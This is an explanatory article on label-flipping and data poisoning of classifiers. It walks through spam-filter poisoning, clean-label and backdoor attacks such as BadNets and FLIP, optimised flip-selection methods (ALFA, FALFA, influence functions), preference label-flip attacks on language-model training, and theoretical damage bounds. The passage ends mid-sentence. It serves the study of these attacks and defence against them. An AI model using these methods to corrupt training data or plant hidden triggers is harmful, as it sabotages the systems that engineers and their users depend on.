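# Label-flipping and data poisoning of classifiers, and why unlabelled and weakly labelled data are especially exposed

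## What is a poisoning attack on a classifier?

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into categories, such as email into spam and legitimate mail, or files into malware and harmless software. Engineers train it by giving a learning algorithm examples, each marked with its category, and the algorithm finds a rule that fits them. In a poisoning attack, someone changes some of these examples or adds new ones so that the trained classifier errs in a way they want.

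Nelson, Barreno and colleagues (2008) described an early attack that needed very little access in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*. Their target was SpamBayes, a spam filter with more than 700,000 downloads. In their scenario, an organisation retrains the filter every week or so on all the mail its staff receive. The attacker can only send email to that organisation, and controls the body of each message but not the headers. The attacker does not change any labels, and every attack email enters the training set correctly marked as spam.

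The body of each attack email is a very long list of ordinary words. SpamBayes gives every word a score between 0 and 1, based on how often it appears in spam and in legitimate mail. In an invented example with 5,000 emails of each kind, a word that occurs in 20 legitimate emails and no spam has a raw score of 0. Adding 101 spam emails that all contain the word raises its score to about 0.83. A much more common word, found in 500 legitimate emails and 10 spam emails, rises only from 0.02 to 0.18. The attack therefore mostly affects words that are normal but not frequent, and SpamBayes classifies a new legitimate email containing enough of them as "spam" or "unsure".

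Nelson and colleagues tried this on training sets of 10,000 emails, half of them spam, from a research corpus. With 101 attack emails, each listing 90,000 words common in internet newsgroups, the filter misclassified 36% of legitimate mail. They judged that most users would then gain nothing by keeping the filter on. The usual summary, that 1% of the messages broke the filter, slightly overstates the attack's efficiency because the messages were enormous. 204 of them held about 6.4 times as many words as the whole original training set.

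This was an experiment, and it was not the first of its kind. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, identifies the first as a 2006 attack on software that writes detection signatures for computer worms. It also records real attempts, around 2016, to poison Gmail's spam filter with millions of emails.

### What training does with an example

An example is a pair, an input and a label. Diochnos (2026), in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, uses the stock illustration: the input is a picture, and the label is the word "cat" or "dog". The loss is a number for how badly a prediction misses the label on one example. In the simplest version it is 0 when the two match and 1 when they differ. Training is a search for the classifier *f* with the smallest average loss over all *n* examples,

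$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell\big(f(x_i),\,y_i\big),$$

where $x_i$ is an input, $y_i$ its label and $\ell$ the loss. In a neural network the search adjusts millions of numerical weights, and engineers settle for a good approximate answer because the exact minimum is usually out of reach.

We can picture each input as a point in a space, with similar inputs close together. The decision boundary is the line or surface where the predicted label changes, for example from cat to dog. A poisoning attack aims to shift the boundary that training produces.

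The label in the formula is the recorded one, which may be wrong. An algorithm that lowers the average loss has no independent way to distinguish a mislabelled dog from an odd-looking cat. Diochnos therefore separates a classifier's risk, which is its error rate against the truth, from its disagreement rate, which is its error rate against labels that may be corrupt. Training can act only on the disagreement rate. A successful attack raises the risk while the disagreement rate still looks acceptable.

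Engineers test a trained classifier on examples kept out of training, because it can memorise the ones it trained on. Its accuracy is the share of these test examples that it gets right. If the test examples come from the same poisoned collection, high accuracy partly measures how well the classifier has learned the attacker's errors. Even with clean test examples, accuracy is an average, so an error planted on a single input barely changes it.

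### Evasion and honest mistakes

A poisoning attack happens while a classifier is being trained, and its effects stay in the model afterwards. An evasion attack alters an input to a finished model. Most attacks on spam filters before 2008 were evasion attacks, in which spammers replaced tell-tale words with synonyms or added innocent words until the message got through.

Evasion cannot achieve some goals. *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2018) describes a retailer who wants a competitor's email to land in the spam folder. The retailer does not write that email, so it cannot alter the text to fool the filter. But it can send its own emails to people in the organisation that uses the filter, and let the filter train on them.

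Wrong labels also arise with no attacker at all. People make mistakes, some pictures are ambiguous, sensors fail, and labelling software has bugs. The simplest model of such accidents is random classification noise, in which each label flips independently with some probability η below one half. Training can survive a surprising amount of it. Suppose a classifier is truly wrong on a share *r* of inputs. It disagrees with the recorded label when it is wrong and the label is intact, or when it is right and the label has flipped, which gives

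$$r(1-\eta)+(1-r)\eta=\eta+(1-2\eta)\,r.$$

This grows with *r*. With one label in five flipped, classifiers with true error rates of 5% and 10% are expected to disagree with 23% and 26% of the labels. Both rates are high, but the more accurate classifier still has the lower one, so training can find it with enough data.

Random labelling errors tend to spread evenly across classes, but a poisoner can concentrate them. According to Diochnos, an attacker, unlike noise, chooses which examples to corrupt and has a fixed limit on how many. Suppose a dataset has 10,000 pictures in 20 classes of 500, and 100 of the labels are wrong. Random errors would affect about five pictures in each class, or 1%. An attacker could put all 100 errors into one class and mislabel 20% of it.

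The line between poisoning and noise is partly a convention. Older theoretical work sometimes treated attacks as an extreme kind of noise, and some models fall in between, such as malicious classification noise, in which an adversary chooses the labels of randomly selected examples. Someone who finds one wrong label in a dataset usually cannot tell which process produced it.

### What the attacker wants

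Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022), in *Wild Patterns Reloaded*, a survey of more than 100 papers, sort poisoning attacks by three goals.

An indiscriminate attack lowers a classifier's overall accuracy, as the newsgroup word lists did to SpamBayes. *Machine Learning Security against Data Poisoning* (2022) describes a version that starts from flipped labels. The attacker swaps the labels on some of the training pictures for a classifier of dogs and parrots, then adjusts the pictures themselves to push the test error higher. The classifier's owner will probably notice the damage, but that is not always a drawback for the attacker. A spammer may be happy if the victim gives up and turns the filter off.

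A targeted attack changes the prediction for particular inputs, or for one class, and leaves other predictions unchanged. Nelson and colleagues also built an attack of this kind. In their scenario, a contractor wants a customer's spam filter to block a rival's bid, so he sends the customer spam full of the rival's company name, products and staff. In the test, the attacker added 300 such emails to an inbox of 5,000 and guessed only 30% of the words in the message to be blocked. The filter's classification changed for 60% of the 20 target messages.

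A backdoor is a learned rule that assigns the attacker's chosen label to any input containing a particular pattern, called the trigger. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) trained a classifier of US street signs to read a stop sign as a speed limit when it had a particular sticker on it, such as a yellow Post-it note. The classifier's accuracy on signs without the sticker fell by less than 1%, so it would have passed an ordinary test. The attacker in their scenario is a contractor hired to train the model, but they carried out the attack mainly by poisoning, adding examples with the sticker and the wrong label to the training data.

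Backdoor attacks resemble evasion attacks because the attacker must put a trigger on a real input after corrupting the training data. But a backdoor lets the attacker choose any sticker as the trigger, while fooling a network trained on clean data requires searching for a sticker that happens to work.

The literature uses the terms "availability" and "integrity" inconsistently. NIST classifies indiscriminate attacks as availability attacks, and targeted and backdoor attacks as integrity attacks. Nelson and colleagues defined an availability attack as one that blocked good mail, so their attack on the rival's bid counted as both a targeted attack and an availability attack.

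### What the attacker can touch

The other way to sort attacks is by access. Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning*, classify attacks by whether the attacker changes labels, inputs or both, and they count wholly invented examples under "both". A label flip changes only the label, such as the word attached to a picture, and leaves the picture as it was. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026) expresses the division with two limits, one on how far the attacker may change an input and one on how far the attacker may change a label. Setting the input limit to zero leaves only label flips, and setting the label limit to zero leaves only changes to inputs.

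Attackers also differ in whether they alter examples already in the collection or add new ones. A disloyal annotator can flip the labels of existing examples, while a stranger can add examples by posting pictures on the web for a crawler to collect. Each flip does harm in two ways, because it removes a correct example and creates a wrong one. Unlike the annotator, the stranger often has to accept whatever label somebody else assigns.

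An attacker who controls the labels can easily carry out a targeted attack by putting the target itself into the training set with the wrong label, which the model then memorises. A competent reviewer would quickly spot the wrong label, so researchers became interested in clean-label attacks, in which every poisoned example carries a label that a human would call correct. Shafahi and colleagues introduced the name. In their method, the target might be a picture of a fish. They alter a picture of a dog too faintly for a person to notice, so that the network's internal representation of it lands next to that of the fish. A reviewer correctly labels the altered picture "dog". Training then moves the decision boundary to keep that picture on the dog side, and the fish ends up there too. *SAGE* (2026), a paper on cleaning poisoned data, points out that such examples survive inspections that would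 immediately expose a flipped label.

The 2008 spam attack was clean-label by this definition, although the term only appeared ten years later. Cinà and colleagues use the term more narrowly, for changes too slight to notice, so an email containing 90,000 unrelated words would be unlikely to qualify.

Poisoning attacks also differ in how much the attacker knows about the system. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about it, which is seldom realistic but shows the worst case. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows less, and typically trains a substitute model, designs the poison against that, and relies on it having a similar effect on the real model.

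### Counting poison, and data without checked labels

The poison count is the number of poisoned examples. The poison share is that number divided by the size of the training set, including any examples the attacker added. *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* (2026) defines the share the same way for models that predict numbers instead of categories. For the spam attack, the share is 101 / (10,000 + 101), or 1%. The same 101 emails make up 2% of the spam class alone, so a share is hard to interpret without knowing its denominator.

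Attack success rate is the share of the attacker's chosen test inputs that the trained model classifies as the attacker wants. It can be very high even when accuracy barely changes. Shafahi and colleagues ran their dog-and-fish attack 1,099 times, each time with a different target picture and one poisoned image among 1,801 training examples. All 1,099 runs succeeded, and accuracy fell on average by 0.2% from 99.5%. The setting favoured the attack because they retrained only the last layer of the network, which had more adjustable weights than there were training examples, so the model could fit almost any training data.

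All of this assumes labels that somebody could have checked one by one, but much data has no such labels. Semi-supervised learning combines a few labelled examples with many unlabelled inputs, often by having the model train on its own guesses, known as pseudo-labels. A weak label is produced with little effort and no individual review, for example by a rule, a caption, a user's click or another model. Pseudo-labels and weak labels can both depend on the input, so an attacker who controls only inputs may be able to influence labels too. Malware detection can already work this way, since anyone can submit a file to a shared threat-intelligence service and antivirus signatures supply the label.

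## How does a flipped label change what a classifier learns?

Logistic regression is a simple classifier, and its algebra shows exactly what one flipped label does. Take a spam filter whose input $x$ is a list of word counts. The filter multiplies each count by a weight, adds up the results, and converts the total into a probability that the email is spam:

$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-w\cdot x}},$$

where $w$ is the list of weights. The label $y$ is 1 for spam and 0 for legitimate mail. The loss is $-\log p$ when the label is 1 and $-\log(1-p)$ when it is 0, so confident mistakes cost a lot.

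Training proceeds in small steps. At each step the algorithm computes the gradient, which is the direction in which changing the weights would raise the loss fastest, and moves the weights the opposite way. For one example the gradient is

$$(p-y)\,x.$$

Each example therefore pulls on the weights in proportion to the gap between the predicted probability and the recorded label.

### One flip against many correct labels

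Suppose the filter gives a spam email a probability of 0.99. With the correct label, the gap is 0.99 − 1 = −0.01, so the email pulls the weights towards "spam" with a strength of only 0.01. If an attacker flips the label to 0, the gap becomes 0.99, and the email pulls the weights towards "legitimate" with that strength. It would take 99 correctly labelled copies of the email to cancel that pull, or 999 if the filter had given the email a probability of 0.999.

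These ratios are large mostly because a well-classified example contributes little to the gradient before its label is flipped. The flip changes the gradient by the same amount however sure the filter was, because $(p-0)x-(p-1)x=x$. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) gives the equivalent result for a method that trains language models on pairs of answers ranked by people. In the paper's simplified setting, swapping the preferred and rejected answers, the counterpart of flipping a label, shifts the gradient by a fixed amount whatever the language model currently predicts. Anyone who holds the data can therefore work out before training which flips would disturb the gradient most.

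The pull of a flipped example also weakens as it succeeds. Suppose the training set holds $n$ correctly labelled copies of one spam email and $m$ flipped copies, and nothing else affects the prediction for that email. Training settles where the two pulls balance:

$$n(1-p)=m\,p,\qquad\text{so}\qquad 1-p=\frac{m}{m+n}.$$

The fitted probability of the wrong class equals the share of wrong labels. With 99 correct copies and one flipped copy, the filter gives a 99% probability of spam, and its decision does not change. The decision changes only when wrong copies outnumber correct ones. An attacker who can flip labels must flip 51 of 100 correct copies, while one who can only add wrong copies must add 101.

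That rule depends on the inputs being identical. Real inputs differ, but the classifier applies the same weights to all of them, so flipping the label on one can change the prediction for another. For example, a classifier might have one feature, one weight and no constant term, and be trained on ten examples that all belong to class 1. Nine have the value 1 and the tenth has the value 10. An attacker flips the tenth label. When the weight is zero, every prediction is 0.5, so the nine correct examples pull the weight up with a total strength of 9 × 0.5 × 1 = 4.5, and the flipped one pulls it down with a strength of 0.5 × 10 = 5. The weight turns negative and the classifier gets all ten examples wrong, although it gives the nine a probability only just below one half. Engineers usually rescale features to avoid such extreme values, but an unusual input can still have far more effect than its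 share of the data suggests.

### Networks and tree ensembles

Logistic regression has one weight per feature, so its fit is a compromise between examples with conflicting labels. A large neural network often has more weights than training examples, and can bend its decision boundary around a single point. In terms of the formula, it can treat every distinct input as its own group. A lone flipped example then has $m=1$ and $n=0$, so the network memorises the wrong label and gives it a fitted probability of 1.

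Memorisation makes targeted attacks easy but helps less with lowering overall accuracy, because a flipped label may change the decision boundary only near its own point, and most new inputs lie elsewhere. In *Fast Adversarial Label-Flipping Attack on Tabular Data* (Chang, Dobbie and Wicker, 2023), flipping a random 10% of the labels in ten datasets lowered small networks' test accuracy by about one percentage point on average.

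A decision tree sorts inputs with a series of yes-or-no questions until each reaches a leaf, and predicts the most common training label in that leaf. The $m/(m+n)$ rule applies inside each leaf, so one flip among 20 examples doesn't change the leaf's prediction. But a tree that keeps splitting until every leaf contains a single class will memorise a flip much as a network does. A random forest reduces this problem by training many trees, each on a random resample of the data, and taking a majority vote. Each example appears in about 63% of the resamples, so the forest can still predict a flipped label for that exact input. For nearby inputs, the trees place their boundaries differently, and the majority usually predicts the correct label.

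This protection comes from averaging, which gradient boosting does not do. Instead, each new tree corrects the errors left by the earlier ones. With the loss used above, the error on an example is $y-p$, as in logistic regression. If the earlier trees confidently predict a flipped example's original label, its error is among the largest, so later trees are fitted strongly towards the flipped label.

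### Why chosen flips do more harm than random ones

Random flips partly cancel out. Flipping a label from "spam" to "legitimate" adds $x$ to the total gradient, and flipping one from "legitimate" to "spam" subtracts it. If the flips fall evenly on two classes of similar size and shape, they mainly shrink the weights. The classifier becomes less confident about everything, but its boundary stays roughly where it was. An attacker can instead choose flips that all push the boundary in the same direction.

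The effect of a flip also depends on how far the example is from the boundary. A support vector machine (SVM) places its boundary to leave a wide margin between two classes. It marks the classes +1 and −1, gives each input a score $f(x)$ whose sign is the prediction, and uses the loss $\max(0,\,1-y f(x))$, where $y$ is the label. An example labelled +1 with a score of 5 has a loss of 0, and deleting it would not change the boundary. Flipping its label raises the loss to 6, and the boundary would have to move a long way to fit the new label. If the score is 0.1 instead, the flip raises the loss only from 0.9 to 1.1, and a slight shift of the boundary is enough to put the example on the side of its new label.

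Flipping the labels of examples far from the decision boundary tends to do the most harm. These flips are also the hardest to explain as honest mistakes, because those examples are the clearest cases.

### The attacker's two-level problem

"Far from the boundary" is only a rule of thumb. The best set of flips is the one that does the most damage after the learner has trained on it, which makes the attacker's problem an optimisation with another optimisation inside it. Let $z_i=1$ if the attacker flips label $i$ and 0 otherwise, and let $k$ be the largest number of flips allowed. The attacker wants

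$$\max_{z}\;L_{\text{test}}(\theta_z)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \theta_z\in\arg\min_{\theta}\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell\big(f_\theta(x_i),\,y_i^{z}\big),\qquad \sum_{i=1}^{n} z_i\le k,$$

where $n$ is now the size of the whole training set, $\theta$ stands for the classifier's weights and $y_i^{z}$ is the label after any flip. The attacker chooses the flips to maximise the test loss, while the learner responds by minimising the training loss. Since the attacker rarely has the real test set, Paudice, Muñoz-González and Lupu (2018), in *Label Sanitization against Label Flipping Poisoning Attacks*, measure the damage on a separate sample of similar data.

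Finding the best set of flips for an attacker is infeasible even for small datasets. Xiao, Xiao and Eckert (2012), in *Adversarial Label Flips Attack on Support Vector Machines*, tried to find the best 20 flips among 300 examples by checking every combination. They stopped the program after a month, because there are more than 7 × 10³⁰ combinations and each requires training a classifier. Flips also interact, because each one changes the classifier that the next one acts on, so a flip that has little effect alone may have a large effect when combined with others. Xiao, Biggio and colleagues (2022), in *Support Vector Machines under Adversarial Label Contamination*, classify the problem as NP-hard, which means nobody knows a method that solves every case in a reasonable time.

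Choosing which labels to flip can be much easier when the aim is to change a single prediction than when it is to raise overall test error. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) considers a case in which each training label adds a separate, known amount to the score of a class. With two classes, flipping a label moves its amount from one class to the other, so the lead changes by twice that amount. If the correct class leads by 9 and its largest contributions are 3, 2 and 1, flipping the first two labels removes 6 + 4 = 10 and changes the prediction. Flipping the labels with the largest contributions first always changes the prediction in the fewest flips. This ranking does not work for overall test error, where the effects of different flips do not simply add up.

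### Approximate solutions

Researchers first approached the general problem with informed guessing. Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2011), in *Support Vector Machines Under Adversarial Label Noise*, showed that an attacker who controls some of the training data can subvert an SVM. Xiao, Biggio and colleagues describe the method as generating many candidate sets of flips, training an SVM on each, and keeping the set with the highest test error. It favours flipping examples that an SVM trained on clean data classifies reliably, and it coordinates the flips in the two classes so that the boundary rotates.

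The 2012 attack, which Xiao and colleagues named ALFA, replaces the guessing with a simpler optimisation. It looks for labels that the original classifier fits very badly but that a retrained classifier would fit well. It alternates between training an SVM on the current labels and choosing new labels for that SVM. Allowing fractional flips makes the second step a linear program, a kind of optimisation problem that standard software solves quickly. The attack then rounds the fractions to whole flips. For 300 examples, this took about three seconds.

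They compared ALFA with three simpler strategies on ten datasets and recorded how many labels each strategy had to flip before the SVM did no better than guessing. The table averages their results for 200 training examples. A linear SVM draws a straight boundary, while an SVM with a radial basis function (RBF) kernel can draw a curved one.

| How the attacker chooses the flips | Labels flipped, linear SVM | Labels flipped, RBF SVM |
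|---|---|---|
| At random | 42% | 27% |
| Nearest the boundary first | 71% | 63% |
| Furthest from the boundary first | 28% | 17% |
| ALFA | 27% | 11% |

In the linear case, an attacker flipping labels at random has to flip nearly half of them, as the $m/(m+n)$ rule would suggest. Xiao and colleagues wrote that ALFA needed fewer flips than the other strategies with both kinds of SVM, but their figures clearly support this only for the curved boundary. With the straight boundary, flipping the furthest examples first took fewer flips than ALFA on four of the ten datasets. Most of the advantage over random flips in that case comes from this furthest-first method, and ALFA's optimisation adds little. With the curved boundary, the optimisation saves about a third of the flips. They also tested a correction to the SVM that the 2011 paper had proposed as a defence, and found that it resisted random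 flips but not ALFA.

Chang and colleagues extended the linear-programming idea to neural networks in an attack named FALFA. It relies on a convenient property of the usual loss, which for a label $y$ of 0 or 1 is

$$-y\log p-(1-y)\log(1-p)=y\,\log\frac{1-p}{p}-\log(1-p).$$

With the network's predictions held fixed, the loss is a linear function of the label. FALFA compares a clean network with a poisoned one, and each possible flip then has a separate value to the attacker. If every flip counts equally toward the attacker's limit, solving the linear program amounts to picking the flips with the highest values. FALFA starts from random flips, retrains the network, chooses the labels again, and repeats until they stop changing, which took two rounds on average. On the slowest dataset it took 22 seconds, compared with 406 for ALFA. The gain was mainly in speed, since FALFA and ALFA were each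 among the most damaging attacks on seven of the ten datasets when flipping 10% of the labels.

The experiments also show that deliberately chosen flips can stay hidden. Random flips lower both training and test accuracy, so the engineer sees that something is wrong. If the attacker instead chooses labels that the network can fit, training accuracy can hold steady or even rise while test accuracy falls, and the engineer may mistake a badly corrupted dataset for one that is easy to learn.

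Another approach, used by Paudice and colleagues, is to choose the flips one at a time. They try each remaining flip, retrain the classifier each time, keep the flip that does the most damage, and repeat. Choosing 20 flips among 100 examples this way takes 1,810 training runs, compared with about 5 × 10²⁰ for an exhaustive search. The method can miss flips that are harmful only in combination, and even 1,810 runs would take a lot of computation for a large network.

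Influence functions avoid the retraining. They estimate how the trained weights would move if one example changed, using the slope and curvature of the loss at the point where training ended. If $\Delta g_i$ is the change that flip $i$ makes to its example's gradient, the test loss changes by approximately

$$-\frac{1}{n}\,\nabla L_{\text{test}}^{\top}H^{-1}\Delta g_i,$$

where $\nabla L_{\text{test}}$ is the gradient of the test loss and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. For logistic regression, $\Delta g_i$ is simply $x_i$ or $-x_i$, the fixed shift derived earlier. A flip scores highly if its input is large, if it pushes the weights in a direction that hurts test predictions, and if few other examples resist movement in that direction. One of the attacks in Xiao, Biggio and colleagues uses a similar calculation for SVMs, treating labels as continuous numbers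 and predicting how the boundary responds as they change.

The estimate is good for small changes but becomes less reliable as the flips add up, because it measures each flip's effect on the clean classifier without including the effect of the others. Defenders can use the same calculation to look for training examples with a suspiciously large effect.

### A backdoor from labels alone

The attacks so far make a classifier worse in general. *Label Poisoning is All You Need* (Jha, Hayase and Oh, 2023) showed that an attacker can instead plant a backdoor by changing only labels. The usual method also puts the trigger into some training images. The paper's attack, FLIP, suits a group of dishonest annotators who label pictures that the victim already holds.

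It works because training responds only to the combined pull of the examples, and different examples can produce nearly the same pull. FLIP looks for wrong labels on clean images that move the network's weights as images containing the trigger would. It does this in three stages:

1. The attacker privately trains a network with an ordinary backdoor, using images that contain the trigger, and records how its weights change during training.
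2. The attacker searches for labels on the clean images that would make a network's weights change in nearly the same way. At this stage the labels are soft, meaning that one image can be, for example, 60% truck and 40% deer.
3. The attacker flips the images whose soft labels most strongly favour a wrong class, and leaves the other labels alone.

The victim then trains normally on clean pictures and never sees the private network. This is again a two-level problem, but the attacker now wants both a high attack success rate and high accuracy on ordinary images. The attacker matches one training step at a time to avoid working backwards through an entire training run.

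Jha and colleagues tested FLIP on CIFAR-10, a standard set of 50,000 small training pictures in ten classes. The trigger was a faint wave pattern across the whole picture, and the aim was to make the network classify trucks with that pattern as deer. With 1,000 flipped labels, or 2% of the training set, the attack succeeded on 99.4% of the test trucks. Accuracy on ordinary pictures fell by 1.7 percentage points, from 92.38% to 90.68%. The 1.8% in the paper's abstract is the loss relative to the original accuracy.

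How much a flipped label helps FLIP depends on how the image affects the network's weights during training, which a person could not easily predict by looking at the picture. To test whether FLIP simply picks images that look like the trigger, a simpler attack flipped the labels of the images most similar to it, pixel by pixel. This attack needed roughly ten times as many flips as FLIP and did about as well as relabelling random trucks as deer.

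The 99.4% comes from favourable conditions, in which the attacker knew the training pictures and the type of network, a small one named ResNet-32. With the same trigger and number of flips, attack success was 81.2% on another network, ResNet-18, and 48.0% on a third, VGG-19. A trigger that altered only three pixels reached 21.2% even on ResNet-32. But the attacker does not need to know the victim's exact network. Labels designed with ResNet-32 and used to train ResNet-18 gave 98% success with 1,500 flips, which is better than labels designed with ResNet-18 itself. The choice of labels seems to depend more on the pictures and the trigger than on the network. *Clean-image Backdoor Attacks* (2024) describes another label-only backdoor and suggests that it may weaken when engineers randomly alter the pictures during training, a common practice.

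Dey and Islam (2026), in *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking*, repeated FLIP to test label audits against it. With the wave trigger and 1,500 flips, they measured 99.7% success, almost exactly the original result. With a small black-and-white patch, they measured 32.4%, where Jha and colleagues had reported 99.9%. Their patch covers nine pixels in one corner, while the original attack put a patch of that size in every corner, which may explain much of the gap.

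They also found that 1,297 of the 1,500 flips were on pictures of trucks, although FLIP's scoring doesn't require the flips to come from one class. Of the 1,500, 1,209 changed the label to "deer". The flips affected 3% of the whole dataset, but about 26% of its 5,000 truck pictures.

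## How much damage does a given number of flipped labels do?

The damage depends mainly on whether chance or an attacker decides which labels are wrong. A classifier can learn well when 40% of the labels are wrong, if the errors are random and there is enough data. If an attacker picks the examples, flipping slightly more than 5% of the labels can make the classifier wrong on 10% of inputs. Collecting more data doesn't help if the attacker can corrupt the same share of it.

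### Random flips and the cost in data

The formula for random classification noise implies that if the flip rate η is below one half, the classifier with the lowest true error also has the lowest expected disagreement with the recorded labels. This holds even when every available classifier makes some mistakes.

Random flips do make good and bad classifiers harder to tell apart. Two classifiers with true error rates of 5% and 10% differ by 5 percentage points on clean labels. With one label in five flipped they differ by 3 points, and with two in five flipped, by only 1 point. Error rates measured on a limited sample also vary by chance, and the typical size of this variation falls with the square root of the number of examples, so detecting the 1-point gap takes about 25 times as much data as detecting the 5-point gap. If a fraction η of the labels is flipped, the gap is multiplied by 1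 − 2η and the data needed grows as 1/(1 − 2η)², which is 2.8 times as much data at η = 0.2 and 100 times at η = 0.45.

Diochnos gives the full theorem, which goes back to Angluin and Laird, who proposed this model of noise in 1988. Suppose training chooses from a finite list of $|\mathcal{H}|$ candidate classifiers, one of which is perfect, and picks the one that disagrees with the fewest labels. Its true error will be below ε, with probability at least 1 − δ, if the number of examples *m* satisfies

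$$m\;\ge\;\frac{2}{\varepsilon^{2}(1-2\eta)^{2}}\,\ln\frac{2|\mathcal{H}|}{\delta}.$$

With a million candidates and both ε and δ set to 5%, the formula gives about 14,000 examples when η is close to zero, 39,000 when it is 0.2 and 350,000 when it is 0.4. These numbers are sufficient, but fewer examples are sometimes enough. Laird later found a tighter bound that grows with 1/ε instead of 1/ε².

The theorem assumes that training finds the candidate with the fewest disagreements. Finding it is NP-hard for some simple families of classifiers, such as rules that output yes only when every feature on a chosen list is present. Logistic regression and neural networks avoid this search by minimising a smoother loss, so the guarantee doesn't apply to them exactly.

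In malicious classification noise, chance selects examples at rate η and an adversary decides which of their labels to flip. This choice gains the adversary nothing over flipping every selected label, because the same number of examples is still enough for learning. Suppose every selected label starts out wrong and the adversary restores some of them. Each restored label reduces the perfect classifier's disagreements with the data by one. An inaccurate rival's disagreements also fall by one if it had predicted the correct label, but rise by one if it had matched the wrong label. The perfect classifier's lead over the rival therefore never shrinks, so flipping fewer of the selected labels cannot make learning harder.

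### What an attacker gains by choosing the examples

Suppose 10,000 training examples fall into 100 groups of 100, and the classifier gives every input in a group that group's majority label. If 510 labels flip at random, each group has about five wrong labels and the classifier still gets every group right. An attacker with the same 510 flips can put 51 of them into each of ten groups. The wrong label then has the majority in those ten groups, so the classifier is wrong on 10% of inputs although only 5.1% of the labels are wrong.

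Diochnos proves a general version of this, in which the inputs are strings of zeros and ones and the classifier can use only the number of ones. For any target error ε below one half, an attacker who can flip slightly more than ε/2 of the labels can force an error of at least ε on any learner that minimises disagreements with the training labels. The strings must be long enough that no group with the same number of ones holds too many of the inputs, and the sample must be large enough to represent every group the attacker targets. Beyond that size, more data makes no difference, because the attacker can flip a fixed share of the labels, so the number of flips grows with the dataset.

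Poisoning can concentrate wrong labels on one kind of input, unlike random noise. If labels are flipped at random at a rate below one half, the correct label should still be in the majority, in expectation, for every kind of input.

Piling up is also possible when chance picks the examples, if the attacker may replace them completely. This is the malicious noise model, in which the adversary changes both the input and the label. Kearns and Li proved that no learning algorithm can guarantee an error below ε in this model once the noise rate reaches

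$$\frac{\varepsilon}{1+\varepsilon}.$$

For an error of 5%, the limit is about 4.8%. The proof needs only two inputs, for instance a common email that makes up 95% of all mail and a rare one that makes up 5%. The label of the common email is known, and the learner has to work out whether the rare one is spam. Suppose there are 2,100 training examples and the attacker controls 100 of them, selected at random. The remaining 2,000 include about 100 copies of the rare email with the correct label. The attacker turns his 100 into copies of the rare email with the wrong label. The training set now contains about 100 copies labelled spam and 100 labelled legitimate, and it would look the same if the true label were the other one. The learner can only guess, and a wrong guess misclassifies 5% of all mail.

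Flipping chosen labels takes even fewer changes, because each flip removes a correct label as well as adding a wrong one. The 2,100 original examples include about 105 copies of the rare email, so an attacker could split the labels on those copies about evenly by flipping 52 or 53 of them, which is 2.5% of the dataset.

These arguments use data that favors the attacker, and they prove that a certain amount of damage is possible but set no upper limit on it. Flipping the label of a single extreme input can do far more damage, as it did when it reversed the one-weight classifier.

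### Random flips in practice

In *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, Khan and Abusaqer (2026) measured the effect of random label flips on two standard sets of small greyscale pictures, MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (clothing), each with ten classes. They took 8,000 training and 2,000 test pictures from each set and trained three kinds of classifier. They then gave random wrong labels to a randomly chosen 5%, 10% or 20% of the training pictures and trained again, without changing the test labels. The table gives the change in test accuracy in percentage points.

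| Dataset and classifier | Accuracy, clean labels | 5% flipped | 10% flipped | 20% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, logistic regression | 90.05% | −2.40 | −4.15 | −7.05 |
| MNIST, linear SVM | 84.00% | −2.75 | −3.55 | −4.95 |
| MNIST, random forest | 94.75% | −0.55 | −0.35 | −0.75 |
| Fashion-MNIST, logistic regression | 82.95% | −1.90 | −3.20 | −5.00 |
| Fashion-MNIST, linear SVM | 76.65% | −5.15 | −6.60 | −6.00 |
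| Fashion-MNIST, random forest | 84.55% | −0.70 | −0.60 | −0.20 |

The random forest lost less than one point even with 1,600 wrong labels, or 20% of the total. The theory helps explain this. About 80% of the pictures of a "3" are still labelled "3", and each of the nine wrong digits has only about 2%, so the correct label is still by far the most common. The linear models lost much more, and one likely reason is a shortage of data. Logistic regression has a weight for each of 784 pixels in each of ten classes, or 7,840 weights for 8,000 pictures, and a model with that many weights can partly fit the wrong labels.

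The smaller differences in the table don't mean much. Khan and Abusaqer used a single random seed, and on 2,000 test pictures a drop of 0.20 points amounts to four pictures. The forest's losses show no trend, and the linear SVM did slightly better on clothing with 20% of the labels flipped than with 10%.

The forest's advantage may also be specific to this setting. In *Robustness of Selected Learning Models under Label-Flipping Attack* (2025), a random forest's accuracy fell almost linearly as the share of flipped labels rose to about 60%, and an SVM held up better. Gradient boosting also did well there, although it lacks the forest's averaging. Engineers probably have to test a given classifier on their own data to find out how random flips affect it.

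Even then, the test would reveal little about other attacks. Khan and Abusaqer also planted a backdoor by adding a small white square to 5% of the training pictures and relabelling them all as one class. The attack succeeded at least 96.7% of the time for every classifier on both datasets. The random forest on MNIST, which random flips had barely affected, assigned every test picture with the square to that class and lost no accuracy on ordinary pictures.

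### Flips in a single class

Dahme (2025), in *Poisoned Acoustics*, flipped labels in only one small class. The dataset had about 9,600 sound recordings of single vehicles at road junctions in Melbourne, in six classes. Cars made up 84.4% of the recordings and trucks 2.7%. Dahme relabelled 48 truck recordings (0.5% of the dataset) as cars, then trained a small neural network on pictures of the sound's frequencies over time. Averaged over three training runs, the network classified 95.7% of the test trucks as cars, and its overall accuracy was 87.6%, the same as with clean labels.

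Simple arithmetic explains why accuracy can stay almost level. Overall accuracy is the average of the accuracies within each class, weighted by the class's share of the test set. If class *k* has share $\pi_k$, and its accuracy falls from $a_k$ to $a_k'$ while the other classes stay as they were, the overall loss is

$$\pi_k\,(a_k-a_k')\;\le\;\pi_k.$$

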